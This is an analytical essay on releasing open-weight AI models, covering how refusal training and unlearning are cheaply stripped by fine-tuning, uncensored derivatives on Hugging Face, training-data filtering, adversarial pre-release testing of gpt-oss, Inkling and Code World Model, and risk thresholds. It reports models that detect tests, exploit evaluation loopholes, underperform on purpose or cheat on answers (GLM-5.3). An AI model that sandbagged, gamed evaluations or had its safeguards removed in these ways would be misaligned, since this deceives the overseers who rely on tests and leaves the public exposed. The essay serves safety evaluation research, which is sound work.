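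Anthropic and OpenAI recently faced a much larger problem. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), they said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

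No single patch will fix this, because every organization that uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. The two companies have moved the deadline for their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Secrecy therefore has a clear purpose, but it may have to last much longer than 90 days. Anthropic was more open when less was at stake. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a digital signature scheme and a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in everyday use.

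Warning people without giving details also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing messages. On December 2 the NSA called for faster upgrades but also joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

It is too early to say how long the secret will last. The joint statement doesn't specify whether the companies found the same weaknesses, but two teams working separately made discoveries of this kind within months. The statement also acknowledges that other countries have capable laboratories.

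For open-weight models, the value of a delay likewise depends on what others can fix in the meantime. A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws could run it on widely used programs, report what it finds and publish the weights once patches are available. Z.ai moved toward this by giving security partners early access to GLM-5.3. Much of this work remains to be done. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defenses against AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But no patch can stop an image generator from producing child sexual abuse material, and vaccines against a new disease would probably take longer than any developer would wait.

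### How open-weight models compare

Attempts to hold back information are most likely to succeed when few people can publish it, the reviewer hears about it early, nobody else is likely to discover it, and authors trust the reviewer. None of these cases clearly met all four conditions.

| Case | Few publishers? | Early notice? | Could others reveal it? | Trusted reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press licensing | By law, but illegal printing continued | Yes, for licensed books | Yes | No |
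| Cryptography review | A few dozen researchers, with more arriving | Only from willing authors | Yes | By some authors |
| *The Progressive* | No, any newspaper could print it | Yes, from a draft | Yes, within about six months | No |
| H5N1 papers | Two journals | Only once the papers were written | Probably | Partly |
| December 2026 cryptography findings | Two companies | Yes | Probably | Apparently, so far |

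Few developers can afford to train an open-weight model close to the frontier, so a reviewer could contact all of them, much as the NSA could contact the cryptographers of 1980. But the developers work in several countries, and an American court order would not stop Moonshot AI from publishing in China. Derivatives are much harder to control, because too many people can make and post them for anyone to contact them all.

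Early notice is easier to arrange for a large model than for a scientific paper. Training takes a long time, and the developer can then test the finished model for as long as it chooses before release. Outsiders can test it before release only if the developer invites them or a law requires it. The influenza board's advice to step in before research begins is harder to follow for models, because developers can't fully predict what a model can do until they have trained it.

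Independent discovery is a more serious difficulty. A competitor can't rebuild a model's weights from a description, the way a reader could learn the bomb's main principles from a letter by Hansen, but it only needs a model with similar abilities. Z.ai and Moonshot AI released strong models only months apart in 2026, so one developer that withheld its model would probably give the world a few extra months at most. That might be enough time to patch some important software, but not to replace the internet's cryptography.

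Finding a reviewer whom developers trust may be just as hard. The Stationers' Company and the NSA both had conflicts of interest, because the Company had a business to protect and the NSA had codes to break. A company that sells closed models would have one too, since it would benefit from delaying a free competitor, and Chinese developers have little reason to assume that an American agency is neutral. The wartime censorship code suggests a partial remedy. If reviewers had a short published list of dangerous abilities and a fixed deadline, developers would have to take less on trust. Those rules would also address two of the Commons' complaints from 1695, about undefined offenses and inspections with no time limit.

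## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public

A reviewer can test only the model the developer hands over, but many users will run an altered copy. That copy may lack a safeguard that worked well in the reviewer's tests, so the reviewer also needs to know how hard the safeguard is to remove.

### Refusals and software filters

Language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on an enormous collection of text. Developers then fine-tune them to decline certain requests, which changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Removing this safety training is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that in 2024 spent less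 than $200 to strip most of it from a model with 70 billion weights.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken them. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes could therefore make it less safe without knowing it.

Software filters are even easier to remove. A company that serves the model to customers may keep them, but someone running it at home can leave them out. Tse and colleagues point out that the same is true of watermarks, the hidden marks that help people recognize AI-generated text and images.

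These safeguards still prevent some casual misuse, because many people run a model as released. They do much less to stop someone who looks for a version without them.

### How many altered models are in circulation

Sokhansanj tried to count the language models on Hugging Face that people had altered to weaken their safeguards. A program searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak", then discarded duplicates and other kinds of models, such as image generators. By September 9, 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories, which are folders that usually hold one model each. These repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts and had at least 43 million downloads in total.

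The altered models made up less than half a percent of the models on the site. Their total downloads were only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the number of altered models had grown quickly, especially in the second half of 2024, with jumps after major releases. Growth slowed in 2025, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new models to alter. Qwen's share of the altered models rose from 17% before March 2025 to 32% afterwards. The most common size was about 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good gaming computer.

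Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and 5 original ones. The requests covered subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. On average, the original models complied with 19.2% of them and the altered models with 80.0%. Some small altered models complied as often as far larger ones. Only about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the alterations had done little obvious damage.

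The count of 8,608 is rough. The search terms included "roleplay", which also turns up models for writing fiction, and the search missed altered models whose names didn't reveal the changes. Several of the busiest accounts specialize in converting and compressing other people's models, so the count includes many versions of the same model. The tests are better evidence, and they show that refusals often don't survive release. But they measured whether a model would answer, without checking whether the answer would help a criminal, so they provide little evidence of how dangerous the altered models are.

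Companies that serve models seem to avoid altered ones. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. People who want an altered model mostly have to download it.

### Trying to remove the knowledge afterwards

Since refusals leave dangerous knowledge in the model, researchers have tried to remove it. Unlearning methods train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Tamper-resistant training adds simulated attacks to make the changes harder to undo.

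These methods have done poorly in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. In their own experiments, circuit breaking soon failed even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject. They decided against TAR, a well-known tamper-resistant method, partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

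More recently, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that a small amount of fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of another unlearning method. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six methods on three models. Questions that used a different chain of reasoning could still elicit facts the models had supposedly lost, and those facts were often easy to restore.

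### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

The main alternative is to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon, using published research as a stand-in for truly dangerous information.

The filter works in two stages. A language model first drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. About 91% of the documents pass this check, which takes very little computation.

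A small AI model then scores the remaining documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labeled examples to distinguish the unwanted material from ordinary biology and other text. The program discards documents that score above a set threshold. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train one of the models.

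They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model received all the data. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and discarded every document the list had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. For a milder version, they used the second stage during the last part of training, where it kept about half of the flagged documents.

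Measuring what the models knew was difficult because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-choice test of this kind of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model, though standard tests may miss subtler damage.

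O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the documents that had supplied the list of terms. In tests of up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by other methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had defeated circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

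However, the financial barrier is low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 for someone who already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect the documents to be the bigger obstacle. The collection they used and its related test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous information should be harder to gather. Filtering therefore protects best against the spread of scarce knowledge and adds little if a short search would turn up the missing papers.

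### Later tests at several sizes

Four studies in 2026 extended the idea. All of them used smaller models than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but each compared several sizes to see whether the results change with model size.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a page about farming may contain one useful sentence about vaccines. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

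Roland and colleagues found the same trend when they removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language. They also found that filtering depends heavily on good labels. When only half of the training data had labels, the filtered models learned the forbidden subjects about as well as an ordinary model would with 85% of its training. The researchers' own method, which stores each subject in a separate, removable module, cut that figure to 60%. A developer could delete a module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users. Users couldn't switch the deleted module back on because it wouldn't be in the published files, but a determined user could still try to teach the model the missing subject.

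Maiwald and colleagues studied models that biologists use to predict how proteins behave. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected their other predictions. The loss was greater in larger models and cost more to reverse, but the cost stayed below $80 even for the largest. The missing protein sequences are public, so in this case a lack of data would not stop someone from reversing the loss.

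In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with regular training steps that push the model away from medical text. This made their largest model 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did.

| Study | Largest model | Material removed | Fine-tuning needed to undo the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Weapons-related biology | Up to about 305 million tokens |
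| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as for unlearning, but only 1.5 times when they removed whole documents |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language | Not measured; they used about 0.5 million tokens per subject |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens with filtering alone, 2.1 million with their method |

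The figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies removed different things and defined recovery differently. But they do show why a multiple such as "20 times harder" can mislead. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, undoing the filter alone took about one novel's worth of text, so their stronger method raised the requirement to about 20 novels.

The leading open-weight models are also much larger than the ones in these experiments. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 110 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The trend with size is encouraging, but a real release may not match the laboratory results. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that developers often don't say how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail.

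### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the missing biology, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the added danger is limited, since a person who can find the passage can also read it. This argument is less reassuring when a model can find and combine hundreds of papers that a beginner wouldn't understand.

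A capable model might also infer what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues note that language models can sometimes infer facts that their training data only implies, and they leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless data. Maiwald and colleagues found a modest example. When they fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its predictions about viruses improved, closing 63% of the original gap on one set of tests and 33% on another. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed better.

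The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to settle this question. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version scored about 50% on the biology test, and they never trained the models to follow instructions. A leading model with thorough knowledge of chemistry and ordinary biology would have a much better chance of filling the gaps left by filtering.

Filtering works poorly when useful and harmful skills overlap. Someone who repairs software needs to recognize the same flaws as someone who attacks it, so removing the harmful skill would probably make a model worse at security and at programming in general. Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity papers, but they left most computer code in the data and measured how well the models predicted text, without testing whether the models could break into computer systems. They acknowledge that a clean separation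 may be impossible for some skills. This gap is serious because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in cyber ability.

Filtering training data also doesn't reliably change a model's tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for habits such as abusive language, which need no special knowledge. Image generators have a similar problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a generator trained without any images that a safety filter had flagged still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. After fine-tuning on only safe images, the rate rose to 25.3%.

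*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters can also remove historical events or political viewpoints. Users would struggle to notice the omissions because developers rarely publish their training data. If a reviewer encourages filtering, the developer should at least have to publish a list of the subjects it removed.

### What a reviewer can count on

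Refusal training and software filters give ordinary users some protection and make it easier for companies to serve the model responsibly, but a reviewer can't count on either to stop someone who is willing to alter the model or download an altered copy. Unlearning is only slightly more reliable against such people, because it has usually failed after a small amount of fine-tuning.

Data filtering can count as a lasting obstacle, but its strength depends on the subject. The case for it is strongest in specialized biology, where the missing information may be hard to collect, and weakest for cyberattacks. The developer should explain what it removed and how. As part of worst-case testing, it should also show that the model still lacks the ability the filtering was meant to prevent after testers fine-tune it on relevant data and give it relevant documents.

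The result of such a test is best stated as what testers needed to restore the ability, such as money, data and expertise. Any figure will become outdated as computing gets cheaper and people find better methods, while the published weights stay the same. A filter that costs $10,000 to undo this year may cost far less to undo in three years.

If a model, even after this treatment, adds nothing dangerous to what existing tools can do, the reviewer doesn't need to rely on its safeguards. If it does add something dangerous, the developer can't make up for a weak safeguard by watching users or closing accounts later. For this reason, Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.ai, want signs of dangerous ability to trigger action earlier for open-weight models than for closed ones.

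## How developers test a model before publishing its weights

The weeks before publication are a developer's last chance to find out how dangerous a model is and withhold its weights if necessary. There is no standard procedure, but the more careful developers follow similar steps. They choose the harms they want to test for, measure what the model can do with its safeguards on, and then fine-tune it as an attacker might and measure it again. They compare the results with models that people can already get, ask outsiders to check the work, and decide whether to publish.

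### Choosing the harms and the attacker

Most large developers test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, because these could kill many people or do enormous financial damage. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main methods. Developers can run automated tests, which score the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. They can ask experts to play the attacker, which the industry calls red-teaming. Or they can run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. An uplift trial comes closest to measuring how much the model would help an attacker, but it needs many volunteers and a lot of time. Most published results for open-weight models come from automated tests.

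Testers can't check whether a model helps someone build a real weapon, so they use stand-ins, such as questions about why a laboratory experiment failed. A high score is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model would help with an actual attack.

The result also depends on which attacker the testers assume. A model that is no use to a professional virologist might greatly help a biology student. Zhang complains that developers often leave the attacker vague, and proposes that they describe one before testing starts, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial before collecting data. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time.

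### Measuring the model twice

Developers first test the model as they plan to publish it, with its refusals intact. They can learn most of what they need to know about a closed model this way, because customers can use only the version that the company serves. The same test of an open-weight model measures only an attacker's starting point, because anyone with the weights can modify the model to remove its refusals.

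A model can score far lower with its safeguards on than after further training to remove them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company published in August 2025. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. With its safeguards on, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to comply and to research biology on the web, it scored higher than the roughly 20% they estimated human experts would score. Part of the gain came from new skills, but a reviewer who saw only the first score would have badly misjudged the model.

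Wallace and colleagues note that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated harm mainly by reporting how often the published version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are becoming a more misleading measure of harm. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. They want testers to consider other alterations besides adversarial fine-tuning, such as merging, compression and direct edits to the weights, and auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal processing.

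### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker, either a person or a group, that understands machine learning, can collect specialized data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then played that attacker, using OpenAI's own best training methods.

They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. To remove the refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a test of general science.

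To make gpt-oss better at biology, OpenAI trained it to browse the web while reasoning and gave it a mix of public and private biology questions. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. So OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

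They compared the result with three open-weight models and with a version of o3 that had no refusals. The table gives the results of their four main biology tests.

| Test | What it measures | How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Above the expert estimate, below o3, about level with the other open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in papers | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
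| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining what went wrong in protocols that experts wrote from their own lab work | Below experts and o3, clearly above the other open models |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

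The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Afterwards the model did slightly better on professional-level challenges that it had not trained on, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the model still scored below o3. On five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't.

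A group of safety advisers inside OpenAI reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of the company's "High" level of ability, which in biology means giving beginners real help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues also write that the release might add slightly to the biological ability that open models already offered.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so those models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores suggest. That made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is an error on the side of caution. Scoring below o3 doesn't show that publishing the weights of a model with similar abilities adds no risk, because nobody outside OpenAI could download o3. The version of o3 without refusals was a stand-in for what a persistent attacker might extract from the public service.

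### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked several outside groups to criticize the method before it ran the final experiments. One of them, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations after reading a draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, probably because it considered one only partly adopted.

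Some of the advice improved the tests. An early version of ProtocolQA overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. METR had paid special attention to this test because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

But METR's task was narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also didn't consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a legitimate biology company that might retrain the model and publish the result. When METR asked what score would count as "High", OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore judge the experiments, but they can't tell whether the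 results justified OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the weights of Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests, tests by four outside organizations and a fine-tuning study.

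The company's staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. They also tried a wider range of harmful requests, including some that required the models to use software tools. Because Inkling accepts text, images and sound, they created harmful prompts in all three forms, and in 17 languages. They paired each harmful prompt with a similar-looking harmless one, which can reveal whether a model refuses too much or too little.

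The outside organizations had early access and divided the work by subject. FAR.AI tested whether the models helped with weapons and cyberattacks, and Scale AI looked for ways to make the models break the company's rules. Handshake AI covered conversations with vulnerable people, including those at risk of suicide. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and whether the models could detect that they were being tested. None of the four found abilities that would meaningfully add to what existing open-weight models could do.

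For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and cyber tasks. These versions gave no more help than comparable open-weight models. This was a weaker attack than OpenAI's. It removed the refusals, but the company doesn't describe any attempt to teach the models additional dangerous skills. The company also reports its conclusions without scores, so readers can't see how close the results were.

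Thinking Machines also asked whether releasing Inkling would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to access, which test scores alone can't show. A model no more capable than its rivals could still cause more harm if it is easier to customize or runs on cheaper equipment. The company concluded that Inkling did not meaningfully broaden access, because models at least as strong in the dangerous subjects were already available for download. It acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier, and it has not yet said what result would make it stop a release.

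### Releases with less thorough testing

Meta tested Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion weights, without malicious fine-tuning. According to its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the testers skipped this step because they assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. They compared the model with three other open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick.

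Code World Model did about as well as the other models or worse. It solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. No model took over any of ten practice machines, even though the testers described the target and its weaknesses and supplied the answer whenever a model got stuck on a step. On Meta's private set of 12 harder challenges, each model solved one or two. Biology and chemistry tests had similar results, and Meta concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

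That conclusion may well be right, because the model was fairly weak and several alternatives were stronger. The assumption about attackers is still a mistake, because people without expertise can download a copy that an expert has altered. Meta's testers also noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a challenge in general terms without trying it, and suspected safety training was the cause. Fine-tuning would have shown how much ability this behavior hid. Meta acknowledges that a more complete test would include fine-tuning and says it plans to add it.

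| Model | Fine-tuning in the tests | Main comparison | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | To remove refusals and add dangerous skills | o3 and three open-weight models | Small addition to biological ability |
| Inkling | To remove refusals | Existing open-weight models | Not likely to add material risk |
| Code World Model | None | Three open-weight models | Unlikely to add meaningful risk |

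Sometimes outsiders run the most informative tests, and only after release. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, so the cyber comparison with Claude is incomplete. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

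SaferAI's finding about ability is the more serious one, because an attacker could have removed any refusals. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also found GLM-5.2 highly capable, but completed its assessment on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the weights came out.

Thorough testing seems to be rare. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed evaluation practices that account for the particular risks of open weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), they reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

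Cost partly explains why some developers skip tampering tests. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and other tampering tests need a lot of computing power, which makes them hard to run across thousands of models. A small developer could not afford to repeat OpenAI's experiment, and doing so would probably be a waste of money for a small model years behind the frontier. Cost is a much less convincing excuse for a company that could afford to train one of the world's best open-weight models.

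### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework that sorts models into three zones in an attempt to link test scores to what a developer should do next.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model maliciously | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
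| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions by the developer and hosting platforms | Limits access or widens it in steps |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" in a subject such as biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation |

A model can enter the green zone only if its likely derivatives are also acceptable, so developers can't rely on its refusals. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, and Tse and colleagues say that hosting platforms and other organizations would have to limit the damage.

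They recommend judging a model's zone by four factors together. Three raise the danger: what the model can do in the hands of a well-resourced attacker, who might misuse it, and where people will run it. The fourth is how well society can withstand the harm. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, which would make some biological knowledge less useful to an attacker. A model in the red zone this year could therefore move to the yellow zone after defenses improve.

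Tse and colleagues also match the amount of testing to a model's ability. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below the frontier needs only a simplified evaluation. Developers should test the affected parts again after any important change, such as new training data or the ability to use more tools.

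This is a sensible way to organize a decision, but it leaves most of the judgment to the developer. The zones have no numerical boundaries, so two companies could choose different colors for the same results, and a developer under commercial pressure would have a reason to prefer green. Tse and colleagues accept that developers will tolerate different levels of risk.

### Is a small added risk small enough?

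OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta all justified their releases partly with the marginal-risk argument, that the models added little to what people could already get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of research on AI risks, describes broad agreement that people should judge openness this way, by comparing a release with existing alternatives such as closed models and other technologies.

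The agreement makes sense because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally good one elsewhere, and it deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. Testing a model without a comparison also tends to exaggerate the danger, because the model may recite facts already found in textbooks.

Each release can raise the baseline for the next one. Suppose each developer may publish a model up to 5% more dangerous than the best one already available, and the first baseline is 100. The first release may reach 105 and the second 110.25. If every release goes to the limit, the tenth reaches 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, so the danger has grown by 63% although each step looked acceptable. After 15 releases it has more than doubled.

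These figures are the most that such a rule would permit. Many models add nothing because they are weaker than ones already available, and defenses may improve in the meantime. But harm may not grow smoothly with ability. If beginners fail at one difficult step in making a weapon, the model that gets them past it could cause much more harm than one would expect from its 5% improvement.

Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of releases could make open models highly dangerous without any single large jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend periodic reviews of the total increase. One simple correction is to keep the original baseline. If the limit stayed at 5% above 100, the second release in the example would fail at 110.25.

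Baselines have changed since then. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Meta then used gpt-oss as a baseline for Code World Model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares a model called Beam with 12 open models in its biology tests, including gpt-oss, Inkling, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It rates Beam's effect on biological risk and on three other severe risks as "Limited".

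A baseline may also include models that should have failed a check. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber abilities available to malicious users. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but if they are right, another developer could match GLM-5.3 in cyber ability and truthfully report that its model added nothing. A purely marginal test therefore lets the least cautious capable developer set the standard for everyone.

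Developers reply that holding back alone changes nothing when rivals go ahead, and some evidence supports them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese developers were training open-weight models to do better at cyber tasks while some American companies slowed their releases over security risks. An American company could not have kept those abilities out of circulation by withholding a similar model.

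The reply works well for a model that only matches what is already available, but it is weaker for one that would be the best available, because releasing that model would raise the baseline. Publishing it would also help rivals catch up, since they could study and build on its weights.

If every leading developer accepts the reply, all of them will publish, each correctly believing that it could not have stopped the others. They can avoid this only if several of them observe the same upper limit. That limit would have to be absolute, such as the point at which a model gives beginners real help in making a weapon, because a relative limit rises with every release.

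### How tests can mislead

Developers usually run these tests on their own models and decide for themselves what the results mean. A delay would lose them customers and attention, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Outside testers only partly reduce this conflict of interest, since the developer often chooses them, limits their task and controls what they see. None of the outsiders who examined gpt-oss or Inkling appears to have had the power to stop the release. Publishing the thresholds before testing would take little effort and would prevent a developer from quietly changing them after seeing the scores. METR asked OpenAI to open its thresholds to outside scrutiny for much the same reason.

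Low scores can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, can involve better instructions, more attempts, extra tools or further training. Meta gave its models ten 15-minute tries at each hacking challenge, with only basic software tools. Its testers found that more time would have made little difference, but they accepted that better tools might have helped. Wallace and colleagues admit similar gaps. Their training data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not try systems in which several copies of a model divide the work, though other researchers had found that such systems improved results.

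High scores can be misleading too. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. OpenAI took precautions against cheating in its own cyber tests because gpt-oss could search the web. The researchers used o3 to list sites with solutions to the challenges, then blocked those sites and any page containing a correct answer. They saw no cheating through the browser.

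A newer difficulty is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might be more careful to refuse harmful requests during testing, or do worse than it could on a dangerous task. Adversarial fine-tuning should reduce this underperformance somewhat because it rewards the model for succeeding, though a model could in principle still hold back on tasks unlike those it trained on. Apollo Research's work on Inkling shows that developers have begun to check for test-dependent behavior before publishing weights.

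Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Testers who turn a model into a capable assistant for making weapons have found a real danger, but if even honest, skillful testers fail, a better-funded team might still succeed. Anthropic faced the same difficulty that month when it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help a moderately funded state weapons program.

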